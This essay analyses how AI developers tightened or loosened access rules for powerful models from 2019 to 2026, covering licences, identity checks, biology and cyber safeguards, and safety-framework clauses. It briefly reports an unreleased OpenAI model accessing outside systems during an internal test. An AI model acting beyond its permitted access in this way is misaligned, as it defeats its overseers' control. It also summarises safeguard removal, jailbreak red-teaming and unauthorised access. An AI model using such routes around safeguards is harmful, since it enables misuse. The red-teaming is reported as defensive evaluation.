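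This was the weakness that Shevlane had identified in software that runs on a user's own machine, and it grows with the number of recipients. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 people receive a file and each has a 0.5 per cent chance of leaking it. The chance that at least one person leaks it is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.3 per cent. Even very careful vetting of each applicant would have left Meta exposed, because a single leak made the model available to everyone.

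In July 2023 Meta released a stronger successor, Llama 2, under a licence that let almost anyone use it commercially. Users had to accept a list of prohibited uses, but Meta no longer examined who they were or why they wanted the model. The main remaining eligibility rule required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to request a separate licence. This rule kept the model from Meta's largest competitors and had nothing to do with misuse.

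Meta announced the change and argued that outside scrutiny makes models safer. It had also tested the chat version for dangerous answers and trained it to refuse them. But it published a base version without that training, and later in 2023 the safety organisation Palisade Research removed the refusals from one of the chat models for less than $200. The leak doesn't justify the new licence either, because the people who had copied the first model did not yet have Llama 2. Rivals had released other open models by then, including Falcon from Abu Dhabi, which weakens the case that Llama 2 added much risk. Llama 2 still fits the definition of erosion, because Meta removed a check on applicants without replacing it with an enforceable safeguard.

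### Cloned voices at ElevenLabs and OpenAI

The start-up ElevenLabs opened a voice-cloning tool to the public in January 2023. Within days, 4chan users had used it to make fake recordings of celebrities reading racist and violent texts. ElevenLabs said it was considering requiring full identification or checking every request by hand. It ultimately limited cloning to paying customers, with plans starting at five dollars a month. The company said that free, anonymous accounts had produced almost all the malicious material.

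ElevenLabs' payment rule tightened access, and it was the only option the company had considered that also brought in revenue. Payment is still a weak form of know-your-customer (KYC) check. A card deters pranksters and gives the company a name to trace after an incident, but it doesn't show that the person whose voice is cloned agreed to it. In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received calls in a fake voice of President Biden telling them not to vote in the state's primary. The man who made the recording told NBC News that it had cost him a dollar and taken less than 20 minutes with ElevenLabs' software. The company suspended the account responsible.

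OpenAI was more cautious with Voice Engine, which could imitate a speaker from a 15-second sample. In March 2024 it said it had tested the tool with a small group of partners, who had to get the speaker's explicit consent and tell listeners that the voice was artificial. It didn't commit to a wider release, citing the risks in an election year, and a year later the tool was still in limited preview. By the end of 2025 OpenAI's developer documentation offered custom voices to "eligible customers", who had to go through its sales team and supply a recording of the speaker's consent.

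Throughout this period, competitors sold similar voice-cloning tools to anyone with a bank card. OpenAI could have argued that the capability was already available and opened Voice Engine in 2024, and Microsoft could have done the same with Custom Neural Voice. Neither did, which counts against the idea that a rival's product always forces a company to lift its restrictions. Voice cloning may be a special case, because it has identifiable victims who can complain or sue, and because both companies earned most of their AI revenue from other products.

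### The missing words "military and warfare"

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned activity with a high risk of physical harm, and listed "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. On 10 January the company rewrote the policy, removing the mention of the military but still prohibiting the use of its services to harm people or to develop or use weapons. The news site The Intercept reported the deletion two days later.

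This rule limited what any customer could do with a model, so it was not an eligibility criterion. It still had the effect of one for armed forces, because a flat ban on military use excluded most of what they might want to buy.

OpenAI announced that it had edited the policy. Its *Usage policies* described the new version as "more readable" and invited customers to sign up for notices of future updates, and the change log called it clearer. Neither description mentioned that a named prohibition had been removed. After The Intercept's article, OpenAI said that some national security work fitted its mission, such as the cybersecurity tools it was developing with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. That was a substantive reason, and OpenAI evidently had it in mind when it made the edit.

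The most important part of the change therefore counts as unannounced. OpenAI introduced no new safeguard for military customers with it, and the commercial opportunity was real, as the company won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in June 2025. Its disclosure of policy changes has since improved. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) lists that month's changes, including approval requirements for national security and law enforcement uses. Meta was more open about a similar decision in November 2024, when it announced that it had exempted US defence agencies and their contractors from Llama's ban on military use.

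### Which changes count as erosion

| Change | How the company communicated it | Best reading |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, full release (2019) | Dated posts at each stage | Planned widening |
| GPT-3, end of waiting list (2021) | Blog post | Planned widening |
| GPT-3, end of product reviews (2022) | Change log | Unsettled |
| DALL-E 2, open sign-up (2022) | Blog post | Planned widening, perhaps hurried by rivals |
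| DALL-E 2, uploaded faces (2022) | Email to users | Unsettled |
| Llama 2 licence (2023) | Public launch | Erosion |
| Military wording (2024) | Described as a clarification | Erosion of a rule on use |
| Azure OpenAI registration (2024) | New wording, with no entry in the release log | Unannounced; erosion unproven |

The two cases of erosion have little in common. Meta loosened its rule publicly, while OpenAI did not announce its deletion and journalists found it. Microsoft's change was the least visible of the three, but it may have added very little risk. A requirement to announce changes would have helped Microsoft's customers and readers of OpenAI's policy, but it would not have stopped Meta from releasing Llama 2.

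In the unsettled cases, the timing is consistent with commercial pressure but can't prove it, because by 2022 one rival or another was releasing something every few weeks. Violation rates from before and after each change would be much better evidence. OpenAI wrote in March 2022 that it was exploring ways to share statistics on safety incidents that year. Figures for the months before and after November 2022 could show whether monitoring actually prevented more misuse than reviewing products before launch.

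## 2025: identity checks, biology safeguards and clauses that let requirements change

By early 2025, OpenAI had dropped its waiting lists and product reviews, so most developers could use its models by opening an account and paying. In April 2025, it began checking the identity of the person behind the account.

### Verified organisations

In 2025, OpenAI began requiring a government-issued ID from a supported country before an organisation could use its most advanced models through the API, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). Each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days. The news item *OpenAI Launches API Organization Verification for Advanced Access* reports that OpenAI aimed to reduce policy violations while keeping the models available to developers in general. OpenAI required verification for many customers of o3,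 its new reasoning model, and for a new image model, and later for some features of GPT-5.

An ID check, like ElevenLabs' card payments, helps mostly after something goes wrong, though it also lets OpenAI stop a banned person from opening another account. In *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models*, the research firm Forrester expected that OpenAI would also want to shut out developers based in hostile countries. Three months earlier, OpenAI had said that the Chinese company DeepSeek might have trained a model on answers from OpenAI's models, a practice called distillation. ID checks make distillation harder, so they protected OpenAI's business as well as the public.

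The objections came from honest customers who were blocked by the checks. In the forum thread *"Organization could not be verified"*, a customer who had paid $200 reported trying a passport, a driving licence and a national ID card without success. Another user warned people not to send their documents to OpenAI's support staff, since an outside company ran the checks. A related thread, listed beneath a post by Kazza, called the new requirement a "Non-Announcement" and had nearly 8,000 views. People whose checks went smoothly had little reason to post, so the threads don't show how often verification failed.

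OpenAI later tightened the rule. By November 2026 it could also check a company's legal name, address and registration against official records, according to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*. Each person could verify only one account or organisation, whereas the original 90-day allowance could have let a single ID cover about four organisations a year. OpenAI also states that nobody can manually override a result. That prevents undisclosed exceptions, but an honest applicant with a bad scan may be unable to get verified unless OpenAI offers a retry or an appeal.

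### Anthropic's ownership rule

In September 2025, Anthropic tightened its rules to take account of who owns its customers. It already refused to sell in China, but Chinese companies were buying access through subsidiaries elsewhere. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) excludes any organisation controlled by companies from regions where Anthropic doesn't sell, including those "more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly" by such companies. Anthropic reasoned that Chinese law can force a company to share data or help the intelligence services wherever it operates, and that subsidiaries could use Claude to train competing models.

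The rule cost Anthropic revenue, possibly hundreds of millions of dollars according to TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025). Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) traces the estimate to an executive who spoke to the Financial Times. Anthropic's annual revenue was then running at more than 5 billion dollars, so a loss of 200 million would have been at most 4 per cent. The rule was also consistent with the company's politics, since its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had publicly called for technology sanctions on China, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) points out.

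Ownership is harder to check than location. Suppose a Chinese company owns 60 per cent of a holding company, which owns 60 per cent of a firm in Singapore. Multiplying the shares gives 36 per cent, which is below the limit even though the Chinese company controls the firm. Anthropic's broader wording about control should cover this case, but only if someone traces the shareholders. A buyer could also lie, as the Chinese laboratories with fraudulent accounts did.

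Both companies tightened their rules in ways that made their models harder for competitors to copy. Meta's licence for Llama 2 had also singled out very large companies. Commercial interest can therefore lead a developer to exclude potential rivals while admitting customers who bring in revenue and don't compete with it.

### Biology safeguards and their exemptions

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections than any of its earlier models. Its Responsible Scaling Policy tied safeguards to what a model could do. The company could not rule out that Opus 4 would help someone with basic technical training make a biological or chemical weapon, so it applied the next level of safeguards, ASL-3, as a precaution. Safety classifiers blocked a narrow range of dangerous content, and Anthropic paid outsiders to look for ways around them. The policy allowed exemptions for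 trusted users if vetting, monitoring and other controls gave equivalent protection.

OpenAI took a similar step eight weeks later with ChatGPT agent, which can operate a web browser and run code (*ChatGPT Agent System Card*, 2025). R&D World reports that the company classified it as highly capable in biology and added safeguards. One classifier picked out conversations about biology, and a second model judged whether the content was dangerous. In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, called the approach industry-leading but asked how OpenAI would vet the researchers it exempted.

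OpenAI's first exemption scheme was open only to selected institutions that already had service agreements with the company. In *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI promised them a less restricted service after reviewing their governance and biosafety controls, and conceded that its standard safeguards could create "high friction" for some researchers. A contract gives OpenAI legal means to enforce its conditions, but requiring one excludes researchers at institutions that aren't customers, however safe their work is.

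In April 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind, a model for life sciences research. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) names Amgen, Moderna, Thermo Fisher Scientific and the Allen Institute among the first customers. The Decoder reported that only enterprise customers in the United States could apply. They had to do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and limit access to approved users in secure systems. By July the person applying also had to pass a government ID check, according to OpenAI's *Request access*.

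OpenAI then widened eligibility in stages. In May it admitted vetted biodefence developers and US government partners, announcing the change in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*. By November it had split the main programme into two access tiers and added a plan for American universities. The table shows the main access routes going into December 2026, based on OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* and *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, the application form for its general models.

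| Route | Who may apply | What approval gives |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted Access for Biology Research | Organisations with a biology purpose that fits their mission | OpenAI's general models, for approved biology work |
| Rosalind Discovery | Organisations with an Enterprise or Business agreement | An older model for everyday research, with stricter monitoring |
| Rosalind Research | Organisations that pass a further review | More permissive work; the newest model for a limited set |
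| Rosalind Academic Plan | Laboratories at US universities | GPT-Rosalind, without API access |

When OpenAI widened access, it also limited what the new users could do. A customer approved for Discovery gets an older model and closer monitoring, and has to apply again for Research. These limits make the change look more like a planned expansion than erosion, though OpenAI has not published how many applicants it approves or how often approved users break the rules.

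The terms for its general models leave more room for unannounced change. A customer must tell OpenAI within 24 hours about any suspected unauthorised access, and must also report material changes to its application answers. OpenAI can change the terms by posting a new version on the application page, effective immediately, and treats continued use as consent. A laboratory that was approved in June has little reason to reread the form in September. (The terms were in fact the same in both months.)

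An exemption can also widen because the model behind it changes. OpenAI can turn off its biology classifiers for trusted customers, so that only the model's own training keeps it from answering dangerous requests. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026) describes tests of a new OpenAI model with those classifiers off. An early version refused about 2 per cent of one set of hazardous requests, whereas previous models had refused all of them. With full safeguards on, the new model refused them all throughout testing. SecureBio reported the problem, and before release OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request even with the classifiers off. If outsiders had not tested the model with its classifiers off, an exemption with the same wording might have covered far more than before.

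### Clauses that let companies relax their requirements

Developers also wrote general safety frameworks setting out the protections a model needs before release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version, made access restrictions part of the case for releasing a dangerous model. For every plausible route to severe harm, OpenAI must argue that users cannot extract the harmful capability, that monitors will catch misuse in time, or that the people with access will not misuse it. An identity check may therefore support a release that would otherwise depend on refusals, and loosening the check weakens the case. The framework calls for a new review after a "significant change in the deployment conditions", but its examples are technical, such as publishing a model's parameters, and don't include admitting more customers.

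All three leading developers also allowed for competitors that were less careful.

| Framework | When the clause applies | Conditions attached |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | A rival passes, or is about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other developers do not adopt similar protocols | None in the clause itself |
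| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival develops or releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards | Confirm the facts; find no meaningful increase in overall risk; acknowledge the change publicly; stay more protective than the rival and share evidence of it |

The reasoning is a form of the availability argument. Anthropic wrote that in such a case its own contribution to the risk would be small. Google DeepMind said that some protections help society only if everyone adopts them, so its own adoption "may depend" on what others do. OpenAI said that a rival's release could limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards reduce risk. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI's clause, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from AI. One objection is that a second unprotected system can add to the danger of the first,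 because it may have more users or be better at different tasks. OpenAI's condition about overall risk formally addresses this objection, but OpenAI itself judges whether the condition is met. Its chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, decides and can do so without the internal safety committee, although the board can reverse the decision.

The requirement to stay more protective than the rival is the strongest part of OpenAI's clause. If safeguards could be scored out of 100, and OpenAI scored 80 and a rival 40, OpenAI could drop to 41 but no further. Two companies with the same clause could not keep lowering their safeguards in response to each other, because the laxer one would have to rise above the other before it could use the clause. But the least careful developer of a dangerous model would still determine how far everyone else could drop, and a developer with no framework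 could make that limit very low. Nobody has such a score, and it is unclear which company is more protective when one has better classifiers and the other vets its customers better.

OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), makes the clause sound narrower than it is, because it mentions only a rival that "releases" a high-risk system, while the framework also covers a rival that only develops one. The framework's change log describes the addition as clarifying a focus on "marginal risk", but the clause gave OpenAI a new permission. OpenAI's safety committee also considers the risk from other companies' models when it decides whether ordinary safeguards are sufficient, and the framework does not require OpenAI to acknowledge this publicly. A rival's product could therefore lower the standard without OpenAI using the clause.

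### Revisions made as models neared the thresholds

OpenAI's 2025 revision also changed the rule for release. The first version, from December 2023, allowed release only if a model scored "medium" or lower with its safeguards in place. The second allows the release of a model with High capability if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI called its old method of re-running capability tests on the protected model flawed, which is reasonable, since a model that refuses a tester may still help someone who finds a way around the refusal. But outsiders can check a score more easily than a judgement that safeguards are sufficient. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* considers the new structure more sensible, but says the document "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI did not say how sure it must be that its safeguards work.

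Anthropic changed its policy on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Opus 4. The revision narrowed the range of insiders whose theft ASL-3 security had to guard against, excluding employees who had, or could request, access to the systems that handle the model's parameters. Anthropic recorded this in the policy's change log, but Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the safety organisation Redwood Research, said the company had quietly weakened the standard just before having to meet it. Stopping a trusted engineer from stealing a model is very hard, and admitting that is better than pretending to have done it, but the timing suggests that Anthropic fitted the requirement to the security it had.

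The February 2026 revision went much further. Anthropic dropped its unilateral promise to stop training more capable models if it lacked the safeguards they required, and separated what it would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. In exchange, it promised regular public reports on risk and a published safety plan. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that stopping would not help anyone if competitors carried on. Under the 2024 clause, Anthropic could lower its safeguards only if a rival was about to cross a danger threshold, whereas the new policy assumed competition from the start. Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, worried that without fixed thresholds danger could grow gradually and never set off an alarm. Anthropic openly announced and explained the change, but the promised reports do not oblige it to stop if they reveal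 a risk.

Concerns about its own models prompted OpenAI's next revision of the framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reports that in August 2026 the company had early evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might reach the highest level of hacking capability that OpenAI defines. Another unreleased model had accessed outside systems during an internal test. OpenAI paused its largest planned training run of one kind, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework and that its new monitoring added about 20 per cent to computing costs.

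The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI had expected to update the text before any model reached it. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached the level, but still linked to the April 2025 version. OpenAI seems to have rewritten the framework later than it had expected, though it was adding costly safeguards at the time.

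### Giving defenders a head start

The frameworks mostly focused on keeping dangerous capabilities from attackers. *Asymmetry by Design* (Ee, Covino and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), proposed getting them to defenders first, which it called "differential access". It set out three levels of restriction for hacking-related capabilities. Developers would promote low-risk tools widely, manage access to medium-risk ones with priority for certain defenders, and deny access to the riskiest ones by default. Some defenders would still get the riskiest tools, so that they could prepare before attackers had something similar.

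The paper proposed choosing among these approaches by a model's capabilities and by the defender's role and maturity. Role means what an organisation protects and for whom, and maturity means roughly how well it can use a powerful tool and keep it secure. The two criteria can conflict, because a rural hospital may badly need help but have no security staff, while a large bank with an excellent team could manage without the model. A developer that gives more weight to maturity will tend to pick large companies, which are also its best customers. Jaya Baloo, a security executive interviewed in Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?*, argues that restrictions can widen the gap between well-resourced organisations and everyone else.

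IAPS later found this gap in the developers' own programmes. Its *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* observes that federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure seemed less involved than big technology firms, and that developers choose partners without seeing the classified intelligence a government has. Access also does little for a utility that has nobody to repair the flaws a model finds. In Lawfare, the people who coined the term "differential access" added that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had a concrete plan for turning access into better defences where organisations needed them most.

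The head start that differential access gives defenders also has to end, so developers have a legitimate reason to loosen their rules later. If defenders need six months to fix the flaws a model finds, opening the model to more people after six months follows the plan. Opening it after two months because a rival has launched a similar product gives up most of the head start, unless attackers can already use the rival's model.

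## February to June 2026: two ways of vetting users of hacking-capable models

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both gave defenders early access to models that could find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI let people apply and checked who they were, while Anthropic picked about 50 organisations itself.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI opened its programme on 5 February, when its strongest model for security work was GPT-5.3-Codex. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), automated monitors looked for signs of hacking, and the company accepted that they might interfere with honest security work. Individuals could reduce the interference by proving their identity. Software developer Simon Willison's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) describes the check as a photo of a government ID, which an outside company, Persona,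 processed. An ID does not show whether someone defends computers for a living. Researchers and teams who wanted a more permissive model could only express interest in an invitation-only scheme.

Over the next three months OpenAI added two specialised models, each for a restricted group.

| Date | Most permissive model | Who could get it | New conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February | Not named | Invited researchers and teams | ID check for individuals in the basic tier |
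| 14 April | GPT-5.4-Cyber | Vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers | Further proof of being a defender; possible limits for customers who let OpenAI keep no data |
| 7 May | GPT-5.5-Cyber | Defenders responsible for critical infrastructure | Stronger verification; phishing-resistant logins from 1 June |

In the basic tier, the safety classifiers refused approved users less often. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) explains that the company went further with GPT-5.4-Cyber by training the model itself to refuse less. Customers could use it to examine a finished program without the source code. GPT-5.5-Cyber added help with authorised attempts to break into live systems. Every tier still barred users from stealing passwords or deploying malware.

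In May, OpenAI said organisations could meet the login rule by attesting that their own sign-on system resisted phishing. It therefore relied on their word for one of the few conditions it had added.

OpenAI announced all three steps in dated posts, but did not say how many people it had approved or refused at any of them. The "thousands" of individuals and "hundreds" of teams it mentioned in April were a target. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) lists 17 companies that had signed up by 16 April, eight of them banks or investment firms such as Citi and BlackRock. Smaller companies appear mainly as recipients of grants, for which OpenAI had set aside $10 million in credits.

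Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* describes a web page where individuals could verify themselves, while companies had to go through an OpenAI representative. Either route led to the program's basic tier, and members then had to make a second request for GPT-5.4-Cyber. OpenAI expected reviews to take time. The published criteria therefore describe the basic tier fairly well but leave much of the decision about higher tiers to OpenAI's reviewers.

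### Anthropic's Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced its own scheme on 7 April. It considered its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Open-source maintainers could apply through a separate programme. Partners shared up to 100 million dollars in usage credits, and Anthropic planned to charge them once the credits ran out.

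The company chose partners based on the software they maintained. A flaw in a web browser or an operating system affects everyone who uses it, so one repair by its maintainers can protect millions of people who never use Mythos. This is a good reason to start with a small group, but the approach doesn't help an organisation whose weak point is software it wrote for itself.

By late April Anthropic wanted to add about 70 companies, for a total of about 120. The White House objected, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* reports that officials had security concerns and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing capacity. A company spokesperson replied in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) that "compute is not a constraint". Anthropic's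 group stayed small in May partly because the government opposed expanding it.

On 2 June Anthropic announced a larger expansion, to about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries. The criterion they shared, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), was that a successful attack on their software could be catastrophic. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new group included power, water and healthcare organisations, which the first group had mostly lacked.

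Each new partner had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access, but the announcement did not list those requirements. Tolomia (2026) reports in *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* that Anthropic also declined to name the new partners. Outsiders could compare the number of partners in April and June, so they knew how much the program had grown, but could not check whether the new partners had met the same standard as the first 50.

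Anthropic had also loosened its rule on sharing the flaws that partners found. At first, partners had to keep them within the programme. By June they could tell regulators, open-source maintainers and the public, provided they followed responsible-disclosure standards, which typically give the maintainer time to fix a flaw before anyone publishes the details. The change probably reduced risk, because people outside the programme can't fix a flaw they haven't heard about.

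### The Discord group

The small group that reached Mythos Preview through a private Discord chat on 7 April bypassed these criteria. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) based its account on documents and a person familiar with the matter. Bloomberg's reporters also saw screenshots and a live demonstration, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). This is strong evidence that the group had access. The claim that its members used Mythos regularly but never for hacking is less well supported, because it comes from the same anonymous person.

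According to Fortune (2026), the group used one member's access as a contractor and guessed the model's online location from details of Anthropic's past practices. Hackers had taken those details from Mercor, an AI training company. Anthropic said it was investigating possible access through a supplier's systems and had no evidence that its own systems were affected. It does not appear to have published the outcome.

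Tech Brew (2026) pointed out that the group had got access to Mythos before the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which defends US civilian government networks. This was embarrassing for a programme built on careful selection. The reported causes were a supplier's access and a predictable location, so stricter vetting of Glasswing partners would not have prevented the intrusion. OpenAI's identity checks would not have stopped a similar one either.

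### Who should choose the defenders

Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at OpenAI, told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*. OpenAI argued that a company should not decide centrally who can defend themselves. It wanted clear, objective criteria, mainly know-your-customer (KYC) checks, that it could automate over time and apply to large and small defenders alike. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, said local water utilities were among those who would benefit, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product*. Government applicants went through the same vetting as companies.

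Objective criteria also make loosening easier to detect, because anyone can compare two published lists of requirements. But they cover only what an applicant can document. A criminal with a clean record and a genuine passport passes an ID check, so the rest of the protection has to come from monitoring.

Anthropic argued for starting with a small group because it expected other companies to have similar models within six to twelve months, perhaps without safeguards, and wanted the maintainers of the most important software to find and fix flaws first. In its June announcement, it wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Both companies therefore expected wide access eventually, but they disagreed about how soon to allow it and how much say a developer should have in choosing the first users.

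OpenAI and Anthropic also disagreed about whether existing safeguards were good enough. In April OpenAI considered its safeguards sufficient for broad release of its current models, and expected versions of those safeguards to be enough for more powerful models. On 2 June, when OpenAI was already selling GPT-5.5 to the public, Anthropic wrote that, to its knowledge, no developer had safeguards strong enough for general access to hacking capabilities like those of Mythos.

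The UK AI Security Institute had run both companies' models through a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 completed it in two of ten attempts and Mythos in three. One extra success in ten is too small a difference to show which model is better. If the two were similarly capable, Anthropic's statement implied that OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 without adequate protection. If they were not, OpenAI's experience with GPT-5.5 was weak evidence of whether anyone could safely release Mythos.

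Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing". According to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*, he compared its offer to building a bomb and then selling a bomb shelter for 100 million dollars, "but only if we pick you as a customer". The comparison was unfair about the money, since Anthropic was initially giving partners up to that amount in credits. Altman ran Anthropic's main competitor. Willison (2026), who had no such stake, thought the restriction sounded necessary (*Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary*).

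On 30 April, Business Today's *OpenAI to roll out GPT-5.5-Cyber with restricted access* (2026) reported Altman's announcement that OpenAI would also limit its new model to a select group of approved users. This weakens his complaint about picking customers, but the two policies still differed. Anyone could use GPT-5.5 with its ordinary safeguards and apply for a more permissive service, while in April almost nobody outside Glasswing could use Mythos in any form.

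The charge that scarcity favoured large customers has better support, but it applies to both companies. Five of the 17 companies OpenAI named on 16 April were also among Anthropic's eleven named partners: Cisco, CrowdStrike, JPMorgan Chase, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Large companies maintain much of the software that everyone else uses, so a selection based purely on risk would include many of them. It would be harder to justify leaving out the utilities and hospitals that Anthropic added only in June. Tolomia reports that in the meantime, large American banks passed what they had learned from Mythos to smaller banks without access.

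### How far ahead Mythos was

If Mythos was no better than models already on sale, Anthropic's reason for restricting it would no longer hold. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and treated finding a flaw separately from writing an exploit, the code that takes advantage of the flaw.

For exploits, Epoch combined about fifteen hacking tests into a single index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of three to thirteen months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five. The two models had scored equally in some earlier comparisons because those used a weaker, internal version of Mythos Preview, or tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

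The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Epoch counted the serious flaws that 21 notable organisations disclosed and found 142 per cent more than the 2025 baseline in April and 262 per cent more in May. That resembles the increase Mosk found among Glasswing firms, but these organisations had also begun to spend much more on searching. The May total was about 3.6 times the baseline, so if the number of flaws found rises in proportion to spending, an older model with 3.6 times the budget would have found as many.

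Curl, a widely used program for transferring data, was a harder test because its maintainers had already searched its code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. Epoch concluded that older models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's main advantages in this task were probably fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws mattered.

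Anthropic therefore had a solid reason to restrict help with exploits and a weaker one to restrict help with finding flaws. The review is evidence against the claim that Anthropic invented the danger, but the warning could still have been marketing, because accurate warnings can also attract customers.

Mythos Preview's seven-month lead in April also meant that the trend would reach its level around November. OpenAI moved faster than the trend on at least one test. On 22 June it released an update to GPT-5.5-Cyber that scored 85.6 per cent on CyberGym, which measures whether a model can reproduce known flaws. Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, scored 83.8 per cent, according to Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026). Epoch considered CyberGym essentially saturated, so the scores don't show that the models were equally good at harder tasks.

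In May, OpenAI had described GPT-5.5-Cyber as mainly more permissive than GPT-5.5, with little added capability. If a customer's approval carried over to the updated version, it could cover a stronger model six weeks later without another review. OpenAI was also giving more organisations access. eWeek's *OpenAI Opens Cyber Model to EU While Anthropic Keeps Mythos Restricted* reports that OpenAI had already offered its cyber model to the EU. In June, it expanded its partnerships with organisations there and in seven countries.

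### Whether Fable 5 met Anthropic's condition

In April Anthropic ruled out a general release of Mythos Preview. It wrote that it needed to make progress on safeguards that "detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs" before letting all its customers use models of that class. On 2 June it wrote that it had "yet to develop" highly robust safeguards against misuse of these hacking capabilities. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5 to the public, declaring in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that its safeguards were "now robust enough for a general release".

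Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave to existing Glasswing partners with the cyber safeguards lifted. When Fable's classifiers detected a request about cybersecurity, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user was told. The cybersecurity classifiers covered a broad range of attack techniques, including dual-use work such as penetration testing. These classifiers and those for biology, chemistry and copying the model together affected fewer than 5 per cent of sessions.

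In Anthropic's tests of these safeguards, outsiders had spent more than 1,000 hours in a paid search for a universal jailbreak, a method that lets someone use a model as if it had no safeguards, and found none. Another outside tester sent single harmful requests, some disguised with 30 publicly known techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none. But the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak during a brief first look. Anthropic thought that preventing every universal jailbreak was probably impossible, so it aimed to make them slow and costly enough for its staff to catch. It began keeping all traffic on these models for 30 days, partly for this purpose.

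Anthropic can hardly have built all this in the week after 2 June. It says it had been improving the safeguards for months, and customers had tested Fable 5 before its release. So either "yet to develop" referred to something the nearly finished system still lacked, or the sentence was out of date when Anthropic published it.

Fable's safeguards probably lacked precision. According to the 2 June announcement, safeguards had to be strong enough to stop attackers and precise enough to let defenders work. Anthropic described Fable's classifiers as strong, but they also blocked many defenders. The public received a model with Mythos's general abilities but without most of its hacking help, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) described it. On this reading, Anthropic kept its condition for releasing the hacking capabilities and continued to limit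 them to selected partners.

The April condition was easier to meet, because it required only that safeguards block the most dangerous outputs. If Anthropic's tests are a good guide, Fable 5 met it. On 9 June, Anthropic restated the condition in stricter-sounding terms, saying it needed safeguards that could "reliably prevent misuse". The UK institute's early progress leaves some doubt about whether Fable 5 met that version.

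This looks more like poor communication than erosion. Anthropic didn't explain what had changed since 2 June, and it hadn't published a target in advance, such as how many hours of expert attack the safeguards had to withstand. It therefore set the condition and judged the result itself. A published target would have let readers see whether the safeguards had improved or the standard had fallen.

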